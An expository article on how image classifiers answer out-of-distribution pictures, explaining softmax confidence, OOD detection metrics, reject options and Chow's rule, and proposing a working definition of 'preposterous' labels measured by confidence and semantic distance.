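# Preposterous and reasonable answers from image classifiers on out-of-distribution inputs

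## What does an image classifier do with a picture that fits none of its classes?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one class, such as "cat" or "dog", from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which engineers train by adjusting the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on many example pictures. The list of classes is set before training and may have two entries or, for networks trained on the widely used ImageNet-1K collection, a thousand.

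Image classifiers routinely receive pictures that fit none of their classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), mentions a food classifier to which users upload selfies. The network still produces an output, which may be an unrelated label at high confidence, the label of something similar, or probabilities spread over many classes. If a mechanism for rejecting inputs is added, the classifier may give no label. Researchers call such pictures out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. They come from a different source than the training data and, unless stated otherwise, show none of the classifier's classes. In-distribution (ID) inputs are pictures of the kind the network was trained on, each showing one of its classes.

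### From pixels to a label

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, where a network trained only to classify cats and dogs receives a picture of an aeroplane.

The network receives the picture as a grid of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. Layers of arithmetic turn the grid into a much shorter list of numbers, the features, which summarise the patterns that helped to separate the training classes. The list has 768 entries in ViT-B/16, one of the networks that *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) analyses. A last layer then computes one raw score per class, the logit, by multiplying each feature by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant. In symbols, the logits are $z = W\phi + b$, where $\phi$ is the list of features, $W$ a table of weights with one row per class, and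 $b$ the constants. The cat-dog network has two rows in $W$, so a picture of an aeroplane gets only a cat score and a dog score.

The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the aeroplane's logits are 1.0 for cat and 4.5 for dog. Then $e^{1.0}$ is about 2.7 and $e^{4.5}$ about 90, so dog receives 90/92.7, or 97%, and cat the remaining 3%. The program returns the class with the largest share, "dog".

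The probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. Logits of −6.0 and −2.5 also give 97% for dog, although a person reading two such low scores might suspect that neither class fits. Because of the exponential, the probability rises steeply with the gap, from 73% at a gap of 1 to 88% at 2 and more than 99% at 5. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, use this steepness to explain why an even spread over the classes is uncommon for OOD inputs. The steepness does not explain why an aeroplane would produce a large gap, but Li and colleagues note that the picture may contain features that happen to distinguish dogs from cats.

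This calculation has no option for "neither". The shares sum to one over the known classes, so a lower share for cat means a higher share for dog, and the class with the largest share is always a known one. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) write in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that machine-learning models in general always make a prediction, even when it is likely to be inaccurate.

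A classifier has to choose one of its classes unless the designer gives it another option. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the simplest way to do this, which is to add a "rejected" label and return it whenever the largest class probability falls below a threshold. A stricter threshold prevents more errors but also rejects more pictures that the classifier had right. The aeroplane at 97% would still pass a threshold of 90%. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, for inputs that plausibly fit several classes, such as a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike anything in the training data. A threshold on the softmax output suits ambiguity rejection, but it catches a novel object only if that object happens to produce logits that lie close together.

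### What a confidence value means

In most of this literature, confidence means the largest softmax probability. With $K$ classes the probabilities average $1/K$, and the largest cannot be below the average, so confidence is always at least $1/K$. This minimum is 0.5 for two classes, 0.1 for ten and 0.001 for a thousand. A classifier reaches it only when all its logits are equal.

The same confidence can therefore mean different things in different networks. A confidence of 0.5 from the cat-dog network means that both classes score equally. From a thousand-class network, it means that one class scores far above most of the others, because it holds half of the total while the other 999 share the rest. The cat-dog network also cannot output a confidence of 20% for the aeroplane, however little the picture resembles either animal.

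Softmax divides 100% among the listed classes, so in a classifier with only dog and cat classes, 97% for dog is relative to cat. For an in-distribution picture, it makes sense to ask how often labels given 97% turn out to be right. For a picture of an aeroplane, both labels are wrong, so any confidence above zero is too high. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded from their experiments that softmax probability alone is a misleading measure of confidence in the ordinary sense.

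### Semantic and covariate shift, near and far

Most training rests on what Yang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption, that later inputs will come from the same distribution as the training data. This assumption can fail in two main ways. In semantic shift, the picture shows something that belongs to none of the classes, like the aeroplane. In covariate shift, it shows a known class that looks different from the training images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Formally, covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, but not the probability of each label given the input, $p(y|x)$.

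The distinction determines what a good output would be. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark for OOD detection, treats a blurry dog as in-distribution because the classifier should still label it "dog". Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), however, count both kinds of shift as OOD in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They object that a single score cannot tell the two apart, even though a corrupted picture and a new kind of object call for different responses. Yang and colleagues also make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a designer may want the model to refuse any picture that departs from its training data, even if it shows a known class.

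Semantic shift comes in degrees. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) imagine a classifier that separates apes from bears. A meerkat is near OOD because it is also an animal, while a house number is far OOD. An ape of a breed missing from the training pictures is neither, because "ape" is still correct. These terms therefore depend on the list of classes as well as on the picture. For example, a wolf is near OOD for a classifier of dog breeds but in-distribution for one with a class "canine".

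Benchmarks classify whole datasets as near or far OOD. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues use two other collections of everyday objects as near OOD, and handwritten digits, street numbers, textures and scenes as far OOD. They removed 1,203 pictures from one of the object collections and 1,305 from the scenes because a picture that fits a CIFAR-10 class, such as one of a truck, is not OOD.

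This reasoning did not work for ImageNet-1K, whose thousand classes are so varied that almost anything resembles one of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the datasets by how hard they were for existing detectors to detect. On ImageNet, "near" thus mainly means "hard to detect" and only loosely means "similar in meaning". The labels also vary between papers. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, lists iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) and OpenImage-O (assorted objects) as near OOD for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues class both as far OOD, and *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) follows their grouping. A claim that a method handles far OOD well is hard to interpret without the names of the datasets.

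### Detecting OOD inputs with a score and a threshold

An OOD detector gives each input a score and uses a threshold to decide whether the input is OOD. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed under the name maximum softmax probability (MSP). The detector accepts an input as in-distribution (ID) if its largest softmax probability reaches the threshold, and flags it as OOD otherwise. The method needs no retraining or OOD examples. It works to the extent that OOD inputs tend to receive lower confidence than ID inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel found this tendency in their tests, even where the confidence on OOD inputs was high in absolute terms.

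Researchers mostly evaluate detectors with two measures, which an invented example can illustrate. A ten-class classifier processes 20 ID pictures and 5 OOD pictures. Its confidence is 0.98 on 16 of the ID pictures, 0.90 on two, 0.70 on one and 0.40 on one. The results for the OOD pictures are as follows.

| Confidence on the OOD picture | ID pictures with higher confidence (of 20) | Accepted at a threshold of 0.70? |
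|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 16 | yes |
| 0.80 | 18 | yes |
| 0.60 | 19 | no |
| 0.50 | 19 | no |
| 0.30 | 20 | no |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random in-distribution (ID) picture scores as more familiar than a random out-of-distribution (OOD) picture, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. With 20 ID pictures and 5 OOD pictures, there are 20 × 5 = 100 pairs. The ID picture has the higher confidence in 16 + 18 + 19 + 19 + 20 = 92 of them, so the AUROC is 0.92. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

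The false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR@95, does fix a threshold, at the point where the detector still accepts 95% of ID pictures. Here that means 19 of the 20, which puts the threshold at 0.70. Two of the five OOD pictures also clear it, so the FPR@95 is 40%, and lower is better. A detector with a respectable AUROC can thus let through a good part of what it exists to stop, including, in this example, the worst case at 0.97. (Zhang and colleagues count OOD pictures as the positives. AUROC comes out the same either way, but FPR@95 taken literally would then be the share of ID pictures flagged in error when the detector catches 95% of OOD pictures.)

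AUROC measures only the order of the scores. If a classifier gave every OOD picture a confidence of 90% and every ID picture 99%, its AUROC would be a perfect 100%, even though it still labelled aeroplanes as dogs with 90% confidence. Something similar happened when Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a digit classifier on random noise. The AUROC was 90%, although the classifier's average confidence on the noise was 91%.

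On real benchmarks, MSP is decent but far from sufficient. Zhang and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, a common network, and measured an AUROC of 76% for near OOD and 85% for far OOD. Using the largest logit instead of the largest probability raised the far-OOD figure to nearly 90% but barely changed the near-OOD figure. The far-OOD gain suggests that the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, carries some information. Images closer in meaning to the training classes are not always harder to detect. For a classifier of the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, MSP did slightly worse on the far group (78%) than on the near group (80%).

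### Four names for related tasks

Research on these problems goes under several names. OOD detection means identifying inputs from outside the training distribution, which in practice are mostly images of unlisted classes. In open-set recognition, a single system must both classify inputs from known classes correctly and flag inputs from unknown ones. Selective classification lets a classifier abstain when its confidence is below a threshold, so that it makes fewer errors among the labels it does give. The goal of failure detection, also called failure prediction or misclassification detection, is to give a classifier's wrong predictions lower scores than its right ones.

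OOD detection and open-set recognition differ mostly by habit. Yang and colleagues write that open-set researchers usually split one dataset into known and unknown classes, while OOD researchers bring in other datasets. *OpenOOD* (2022), the forerunner of the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, observed that the gap between the two fields was shrinking.

Failure detection has a different goal from OOD detection. If a classifier labels a blurry dog "cat", an OOD detector should accept the picture because dog is a known class, but a failure detector should reject it because the label is wrong. Jaeger and colleagues therefore object to the usual OOD tests, which reward a detector for accepting misclassified ID pictures. Some papers, including the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), confine failure detection and selective classification to ID data. Jaeger and colleagues apply failure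 detection to every kind of shift, including new classes. When they compared methods from all these fields on that basis, plain softmax confidence performed best overall.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained two networks on CIFAR-100, one in the standard way and one with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training picture into another. The CutMix network was better at flagging handwritten digits as OOD but worse at giving low confidence to its own errors on ID pictures, so success at one task does not guarantee success at the other. They propose two scores with separate thresholds, one for whether the input is ID and one for whether to trust the label. This helped noticeably with far OOD and only marginally with near OOD. Their measure of risk counts each accepted OOD picture as one failure, whatever label it received, so a wolf accepted as "dog"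 counts the same as an aeroplane accepted as "dog".

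## When is an answer preposterous, and when is it reasonable?

Most of the measures described so far treat every label on an unlisted object as equally wrong, but most people would find "dog" an understandable answer for a wolf and an absurd one for an aeroplane. Researchers have no settled term for absurd answers, although several have come close to one while studying other mistakes.

### The nearest existing terms

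*Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal* (Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) calls a mistake "egregious" or "inexplicable" when the wrong label is so far in meaning from the right one that it surprises people, as when a classifier labels a dog as an airplane. A mistake that lands on a class close in meaning is "explicable", or reasonable. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed the remaining errors of leading ImageNet models by hand and sorted them into major and minor mistakes. A major mistake is obviously wrong to anyone who understands the class definitions, such as "jigsaw puzzle" for a picture of dough. A minor mistake is subtler, such as "Great Pyrenees" for a kuvasz, another large white dog. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) uses "plausible" and "implausible" for much the same contrast. The term "severe failure" is less suitable because it suggests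 harm, and a label can be absurd without harming anyone.

None of these terms applies directly to OOD inputs. They mostly compare the wrong label with a right one on the classifier's list, and a cat-dog classifier has no right label for an aeroplane. One of Vasudevan and colleagues' categories does cover pictures of things that are missing from ImageNet but similar to a listed class, such as a chinchilla labelled "hamster". The definitions also leave out confidence, so labelling an aeroplane "dog" would be just as egregious at 53% confidence as at 97%.

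Jaeger and colleagues, by contrast, use "overconfidence" for high confidence in any wrong prediction, regardless of how close the predicted label is in meaning to what the image shows.

Other terms describe the picture rather than the answer. For a cat-dog classifier, *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (Li, 2020) calls a dog of an unseen breed "unfamiliar" and a pizza "non-applicable". *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) refers to inputs "wildly different" from the training data. But a system can respond sensibly to a pizza by declining to label it, so absurdity has to be a property of the answer.

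### A working definition

The following definition is a working one and comes from no paper. It depends on whether the system abstained, on its confidence $c$, and on the semantic distance $d$ between the label and what the picture shows. The distance runs from 0 (the same thing) to 1 (unrelated) and can come from human ratings or from a hierarchy of concepts. An output is preposterous when

$$\text{the system did not abstain,} \quad c \ge \tau_K \quad \text{and} \quad d \ge \delta,$$

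where $\tau_K$ is the confidence threshold for a classifier with $K$ classes and $\delta$ is the distance threshold. Anyone who reports a rate of preposterous outputs needs to state both thresholds and the way of measuring distance, because a change in any of them changes the rate.

An output is reasonable if the system abstains, if its confidence is low, or if the label is close in meaning and the task allows near labels. Some answers are neither reasonable nor preposterous. For example, labeling a wolf "dog" is fine in a program that sorts holiday photographs, but falls into this middle group in a camera that should warn a shepherd about wolves, where it is a failure.

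Four outputs of a cat-dog classifier illustrate the definition. The thresholds are 0.9 for confidence and 0.5 for distance. The examples use invented distances of 0.2 between a wolf and a dog and 0.9 between an aeroplane and a dog.

| Picture | Output | Confident? | Far in meaning? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | "dog", 0.95 | yes | no | reasonable if the task allows near labels |
| Aeroplane | "dog", 0.97 | yes | yes | preposterous |
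| Aeroplane | "dog", 0.53 | no | yes | reasonable if the next step uses the confidence |
| Aeroplane | abstention | – | – | reasonable |

The aeroplane at 0.53 is the most debatable of the four. The label "dog" is as absurd as at 0.97, and only the near tie with "cat", at 0.47, makes the answer more reasonable. A program that stores only the top label will record a dog in both cases. A blurred photograph of a pet could also produce 0.53, so even a user who sees the number may conclude that the image shows a cat or a dog but is too unclear to tell which, when it shows neither.

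*Classification with Reject Option* studies conformal prediction, which can distinguish ambiguous inputs from novel ones. For each class, the method computes a p-value, the share of examples that look at least as strange as the new picture would if it belonged to that class. It then outputs the set of all classes whose p-values exceed a chosen level, say 0.05. If the only classes are dog and cat, a clear photograph of a dog might get 0.60 for dog and 0.01 for cat, so the set contains only "dog". A blurred pet might get 0.40 and 0.35, so the set contains both labels, which amounts to an ambiguity rejection. If an aeroplane gets 0.02 and 0.01, the set is empty, which amounts to a novelty rejection.

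The paper always counts an empty set as an error and a set with both labels as correct, which is right as long as every picture shows a cat or a dog. For an aeroplane, the empty set is the only correct output. Whether the method produces one depends on how it measures strangeness. If it uses only the softmax probabilities, an aeroplane for which the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 97% looks like a typical dog.

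### Why the confidence threshold depends on the number of classes

A threshold of 0.9 suits two classes but not a thousand. Suppose that one logit is 3.5 higher than all the others, which are equal. The top class then receives

$$c = \frac{e^{3.5}}{e^{3.5} + K - 1},$$

which is 97% for two classes, 79% for ten and 3% for a thousand. The top class leads each rival by the same margin in all three networks, but in the larger ones more rivals share the total.

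The threshold for calling an answer confident should depend on the number of classes. About 0.9 works for two classes and about 0.5 for a thousand. With two classes, the top label always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so "more than half" is a useless test. With a thousand classes, a threshold of 0.9 is too high, because an aeroplane labelled "beagle" at 0.8 would count as a low-confidence answer, although most people would take that number seriously. These thresholds are conventions, and a designer with enough in-distribution pictures could instead use the typical confidence of the classifier's correct labels.

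*Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) includes a borderline case for the thousand-class threshold, a photograph of Muhammad Ali standing over Sonny Liston in their 1965 rematch. Boxing is not among the classes of the ImageNet challenge. Inception-v4, an ImageNet network, gave "volleyball" a probability of 0.38, and its top five labels, all related to sport, totaled 0.78. "Preposterous" seems too strong for this answer because volleyball is at least a sport and 0.38, though 380 times an even share, is below 0.5.

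### Did the classifier ever claim that the aeroplane is a dog?

A defender of the classifier could object that nothing preposterous has happened, because softmax gives probabilities on the assumption that one of the listed classes is right. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, spell out this assumption. They write $d_{in}$ for the condition that the picture is in-distribution, and argue that the number a standard classifier computes for class $y$ and picture $x$ is

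$$p(y \mid d_{in}, x) = \frac{p(y, d_{in} \mid x)}{p(d_{in} \mid x)}.$$

In their example, an OOD picture has a 0.1 probability of being in-distribution and a 0.09 probability of being both in-distribution and in the top class. Both numbers are suitably low, but dividing 0.09 by 0.1 gives 0.9. For the aeroplane, dividing 0.097 by 0.1 would give the 97%. On this reading, "dog, 97%" means "if this is a cat or a dog, it is a dog with 97% probability", not that the aeroplane is a dog.

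The objection is mathematically right, and it also shows why nobody can correct the 97% from that number alone. If the picture is certainly in-distribution, the probability that it shows a dog is 97%. If the probability of being in-distribution is one in a thousand, the probability of a dog is below 0.1%. A standard classifier does not compute the probability that a picture is in-distribution, and Hsu and colleagues note that there is no principled way to learn it without OOD examples or added assumptions.

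However, the people and programs that receive the number tend to drop the condition. *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks using Distance to Modelled Embedding* (2021) describes the softmax value as the predicted probability that the input belongs to the class, without stating the condition. It also reports that softmax confidence is often encountered in deployed systems. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) quotes an earlier complaint by Gal and Ghahramani that softmax output is "often erroneously interpreted as model confidence". In *Dealing with Overconfidence in Neural Networks*, Ramkissoon (2020) gave a photograph of himself to a classifier he had trained on cats, dogs and wild animals, and reported that it was "98% confident I'm a dog".

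These remarks come from people who build or study classifiers, and they don't measure what ordinary users believe. But if the builders leave out the condition "if this is a cat or a dog", users are unlikely to restore it. Code that only compares a confidence of 0.97 with a threshold of 0.9 can't restore it either. Wang and colleagues describe a self-driving car that refers road signs to a person whenever the classifier's confidence is low. If the classifier labels an unfamiliar object with high confidence, the car won't refer it to the person.

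The definition therefore applies to what a system passes on to its users or to other software. If the picture shows an aeroplane, displaying "dog, 97%" is preposterous, while displaying "if this is a cat or a dog: dog, 97%" is clumsy but accurate. The network does the same arithmetic in both cases.

### Costs and Chow's rule

Whether a near label is better than no label depends on the penalty assigned to each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 1 for a near label, 10 for a far label, and 2 for an abstention, because a person then has to look at the picture. The system should then label the wolf "dog", since the penalty is lower than for abstaining. If a person can check pictures easily and the penalty for abstaining is only 0.5, the system should abstain. For the aeroplane, which gets a far label, the system should abstain in both cases.

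A real system does not know what the picture shows, so it has to weigh the costs by probabilities. Suppose the picture certainly shows neither a cat nor a dog, and let $q$ be the probability that "dog" is a far label. The expected cost of answering "dog" is then

$$(1-q) \times 1 + q \times 10 = 1 + 9q.$$

With abstention at 2, answering pays only while $q$ is below 1/9, or about 11%. With abstention at 0.5 it never pays.

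The same comparison underlies Chow's rule, the classic result on when a classifier should abstain. C. K. Chow began this work in 1957, and Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described an optimal rule for rejecting inputs and related the error rate to the rejection rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states the general principle that a classifier should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining.

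The usual textbook version charges 1 for any wrong label, nothing for a right one, and $r$ for an abstention. If the top class has probability $p$, answering costs $1-p$ on average. The classifier should therefore abstain when

$$p \le 1 - r.$$

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives this formula for any number of classes. In the two-class example of *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0.2 for an abstention, so the threshold is 0.8. All probabilities above the threshold, such as 0.88 and 0.96, lead to the same decision. Penalties of 10 and 2 have the same ratio and give the same threshold.

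If a designer uses softmax probabilities in this rule, the aeroplane at 0.53 has an expected loss of 10 × 0.47 = 4.7, which is more than 2, so the system abstains. The aeroplane at 0.97 has an expected loss of 10 × 0.03 = 0.3, so the system answers "dog" and the actual loss is 10. The rule works well on blurred pets but fails on confident errors like this one, which the definition calls preposterous.

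Chow's rule fails on out-of-distribution pictures because of the probabilities it uses. The rule is optimal when the classifier has the true probability of each class and every picture belongs to one of the listed classes. An ordinary classifier cannot recognise pictures that belong to none of them because, as Hendrickx and colleagues explain, it learns how likely each label is for a given picture, $P(Y|X)$, but not how common such pictures are, $P(X)$.

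*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the best rule for a mixture of ID and OOD inputs. The rule combines the expected loss from a wrong label with a likelihood ratio, which is how probable the picture is among OOD inputs divided by how probable it is among ID inputs. If there are no OOD inputs, the rule reduces to the ordinary one based on expected loss alone.

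*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) sets separate costs for rejecting an ID picture, $c_{in}$, and for accepting an OOD picture, $c_{out}$. With equal weight on the two sources, its loss function leads to abstention when

$$(1 - c_{in} - c_{out})(1 - p) + c_{out}\,\frac{P_{out}(x)}{P_{in}(x)} > c_{in}.$$

If $c_{in} = 0.2$, $c_{out} = 0.4$, and pictures like the aeroplane are 20 times as common among OOD inputs as among ID inputs, then at a softmax confidence of 97% the left side is 0.4 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 20, or about 8, so the system abstains. For an ordinary dog at the same confidence, of a kind 100 times as common among ID inputs as among OOD inputs, the left side is 0.012 + 0.004 = 0.016, so the system labels it. The same paper constructs a case in which the optimal rule rejects every picture while Chow's rule accepts them all.

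This rule still assigns the same cost, $c_{out}$, to a wolf labelled "dog" as to an aeroplane labelled "dog". A designer could replace $c_{out}$ with a cost that depends on both the picture and the label, to recover the distinction between 1 and 10. But that requires some idea of which unlisted objects will turn up, and OOD inputs are difficult largely because nobody knows this in advance.

### When the task overrules resemblance

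A label's cost depends on what someone does with it, and this need not follow its distance in meaning. Olmo and colleagues give the example of a kangaroo, which one of their networks had labelled "bottle". Taken by itself, they write, "boy" might also seem an inexplicable label for a kangaroo. For a self-driving car in Australia, though, "boy" may be much the better mistake, because the car would still stop. A car that sees a bottle might drive on. (Kangaroo is one of the classes of CIFAR-100, so this is an error on a known class, but the reasoning carries over to unlisted objects.)

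The example does not fully separate the effect of the task from the effect of resemblance, since a boy and a kangaroo are both mammals and "boy" is arguably the nearer label. A clearer example is a car that brakes for people and large animals but not for small ones. "Rabbit" is closer to "kangaroo" than "boy" is, but it is the more dangerous label because the car would not brake.

A small semantic distance can also make a terrible mistake look mild. Olmo and colleagues cite the labelling of dark-skinned people as primates. Most hierarchies of concepts place humans close to other primates, so a threshold on semantic distance would count this label as a minor error, although it is degrading and repeats a racist stereotype. A designer has to give such labels a high penalty regardless of distance.

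"Preposterous" describes how badly a confident label fits the picture, and it makes sense to judge that separately from the consequences of relying on the label. A person who looks at a picture of a kangaroo may find the label "boy" preposterous, while the engineer who designed a car's brakes may find it acceptable because the car should brake for either.

### Hard cases

Some pictures do not show one clear thing, and then the distance in the definition needs a convention.

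Random noise shows no object, so the simplest convention is to give every label the maximum distance. Only confidence then determines whether an answer is preposterous. By that convention, the digit classifier that averaged 91% confidence on noise in Hendrycks and Gimpel's test gave preposterous answers. Confidence can be much lower with a thousand classes. *Cautious Deep Learning* reports that Inception-v4 gave "kite" an average of about 8% on random noise, and that its top five classes together held about 20%. That is far more than the 0.5% that five classes would hold under an even spread, but few people would act on a label with 8% confidence. The paper's own method can return an empty set of labels, and it did so for all 100 noise images.

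When a picture shows several objects, it is fair to compare the classifier's answer with the visible object closest to it. Olmo and colleagues discuss a CIFAR-100 picture that is officially labelled "television" and shows a person on the screen. A standard network answered "snake", while a version they had trained to prefer near labels answered "boy". Both answers count as wrong on the benchmark, although "boy" describes something in the picture. Similarly, a photograph of an aeroplane with a dog in front of it is not OOD for a cat-dog classifier, and "dog" is correct. Li and colleagues found on ImageNet that pictures with several objects often receive low confidence even when they are in-distribution.

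A scene can also suggest an object that it does not contain. In an example from Vasudevan and colleagues, a network labelled a desk with a monitor and a mouse "desktop computer". The label is wrong because no computer is visible, but it is hardly absurd. They also warn against judging labels too quickly. One network labelled a yellow car "taxi cab", although the car had no other obvious sign of being a taxi. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis, and found that the label was right.

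Hsu and colleagues count a sketch or cartoon of a known class as covariate shift, so "dog" is the correct label for a cartoon dog, and it is as preposterous for a cartoon aeroplane as for a photograph of one. Labels for abstract art are harder to judge. *Cautious Deep Learning* also tested 11 paintings, and Inception-v4 gave seven of them labels such as "ant", "poncho" and "spider web" with a probability above 0.5. "Poncho" is hard to defend unless the canvas looks like woven cloth, but a person might well see a spider web in a tangle of thin painted lines.

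For written symbols, shape matters more than meaning. When Wang and colleagues tested a digit classifier on characters from other alphabets, they removed those that a person would read as digits. If a foreign letter looks exactly like a 3, "3" is a reasonable answer, even if the letter has little to do with the number. Shape is a weaker justification for photographs of ordinary objects. Jaeger and colleagues show hot-air balloons that a classifier confused with volleyballs. The mistake is easy to understand because both are round and panelled, but "volleyball" is useless to someone who wants to know what is in the sky, so under the definition it is far in meaning.

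Finally, some images are unclear even to people. In one of their rating tasks, Olmo and colleagues let participants skip low-quality pictures they could not make sense of. Vasudevan and colleagues marked a label "unclear" when their reviewers remained tied after discussion, and they acknowledge that the reviewers' view of the world influenced their judgements of severity. If people cannot say what a picture shows, they cannot say how far a label is from it. Such pictures belong in a separate count, because guessing at that distance would arbitrarily raise or lower the rate of preposterous outputs.

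## How can the unreasonableness of a wrong label be measured?

The working definition of a preposterous answer depends on the semantic distance between the label and what the picture shows. Researchers have estimated this distance by asking people, counting steps in a hierarchy of concepts, and giving a language model the names of the two things. They developed these methods almost entirely on pictures for which one of the classifier's labels is correct, so the methods need some adapting for cases like a picture of an aeroplane given to a cat-dog classifier.

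### Asking people which confusions they would accept

Olmo and colleagues paid 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate confusions between the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Each worker answered one question per class. The worker saw 36 sample pictures of the class and rated how reasonable it would be to mistake it for each of the other nine, from 0 ("highly unreasonable") to 4 ("highly reasonable"). Two extra questions with obvious answers exposed anyone who was clicking at random.

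The method is quick and cheap, at about ten minutes and two dollars per worker, but it rates pairs of classes rather than individual pictures. Mistaking a dog for a cat gets the same score even when that dog looks like a cat from behind. The work also grows quickly with the number of classes. CIFAR-100 has 4,950 pairs and ImageNet-1K has nearly half a million, and Olmo and colleagues did not collect ratings for either.

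They compared their ratings with CIFAR-10H, a collection of human labels that Peterson and colleagues published in 2019. It contains 511,400 answers from 2,571 people who classified 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, about 50 answers per picture. If 40 people call a blurry animal a cat and 10 call it a dog, the picture counts as 80% cat and 20% dog. Averaging these percentages over all the pictures of a class shows how often people mistake that class for each of the others.

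These averages measure which mistakes people make, not which ones they would forgive. Trucks and automobiles were less similar in CIFAR-10H than in the workers' ratings, probably because people can easily tell the two apart in a picture but still find the confusion understandable. CIFAR-10H is also of little use for judging which absurd labels are worse, because hardly anyone mistakes a dog for a ship or an airplane.

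### Counting steps in WordNet

WordNet is a database of English words that arranges nouns from the general to the specific. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, so anyone can compute distances between them without new ratings. A much simplified tree shows how:

```
object
├── animal
│   ├── canine
│   │   ├── dog
│   │   └── wolf
│   └── feline
│       └── cat
└── vehicle
    └── aircraft
        └── aeroplane
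```

One measure counts the steps between the two words in the tree. Olmo and colleagues used a version called path similarity, which is 1 divided by one more than the number of steps, so a word has a similarity of 1 with itself. Another measure finds the lowest common ancestor, the most specific concept that covers both words, and takes its height above the bottom of the tree.

| Pair | Steps | Path similarity | Lowest common ancestor | Height |
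|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, wolf | 2 | 1/3 | canine | 1 |
| dog, cat | 4 | 1/5 | animal | 2 |
| dog, aeroplane | 6 | 1/7 | object | 3 |

Both measures rank the pairs in the same order but give different distances. Dividing each height by the height of the tree gives 0.33 for the wolf, 0.67 for the cat and 1 for the aeroplane. Subtracting the path similarity from 1 gives 0.67, 0.80 and 0.86 for the same three. With a distance threshold of 0.5, "dog" is a near label for a wolf under the first measure and a far one under the second.

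WordNet also divides some parts of the world more finely than others, so the same number of steps can separate similar things in one branch and very different things in another. Vasudevan and colleagues checked this against their own review of ImageNet mistakes. When the wrong label and the right one shared a parent in WordNet, the reviewers judged 80.9% of the mistakes to be fine-grained, meaning that the classifier had confused two similar things. When the nearest shared ancestor was three levels up, they still judged 54.3% to be fine-grained. They even counted confusing "goblet" with "vase" as fine-grained, though the two are four levels from their shared ancestor. A large WordNet distance is therefore weak evidence that a particular mistake is absurd.

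### Averaging severity over many mistakes

In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) define the severity of a mistake as the height of the lowest common ancestor of the predicted and correct classes in a class hierarchy. They compared well-known ImageNet classifiers from several years and found that the newer ones made far fewer mistakes, but the distribution of severities had hardly changed. They suspected that standard training was partly responsible, because it treats all wrong classes alike.

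They tried two changes to the training. Hierarchical cross-entropy breaks each label into a chain of decisions (animal or vehicle, canine or feline, dog or wolf) and gives the more general decisions greater weight. The soft-label method gives part of the target probability to related classes. If $d(A,C)$ is the height of the lowest common ancestor of classes $A$ and $C$, divided by the height of the tree, then the target for class $A$ when the picture shows class $C$ is

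$$y_A = \frac{e^{-\beta d(A,C)}}{\sum_B e^{-\beta d(B,C)}}.$$

In the small tree above, with $\beta = 5$, the targets for a picture of a dog are about 81% for dog, 15% for wolf, 3% for cat and 0.5% for aeroplane. A larger $\beta$ moves the target for dog closer to 100%.

The next table gives their results on a 608-class version of ImageNet with a tree of height 13, for settings that weight the hierarchy heavily.

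| Training | Pictures classified wrongly | Average height per mistake | Average height per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.58% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy | 37.24% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| Soft labels | 37.29% | 6.62 | 2.47 |

The average severity of a mistake fell, and the drop is larger than it looks because the number of classes under an ancestor grows exponentially with its height. But there were more mistakes, and the average severity over all pictures, counting correct answers as zero, rose.

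These averages don't establish that any severe mistakes disappeared. Hierarchical cross-entropy produced about 5.7 more mistakes than standard training per 100 pictures. If all the old mistakes had stayed the same and the new ones had an average height of 4.4, the average per mistake would also have fallen from 6.97 to 6.58. A classifier can lower its average severity by getting easy pictures slightly wrong. Counting severe mistakes or preposterous answers per 100 pictures would avoid this problem.

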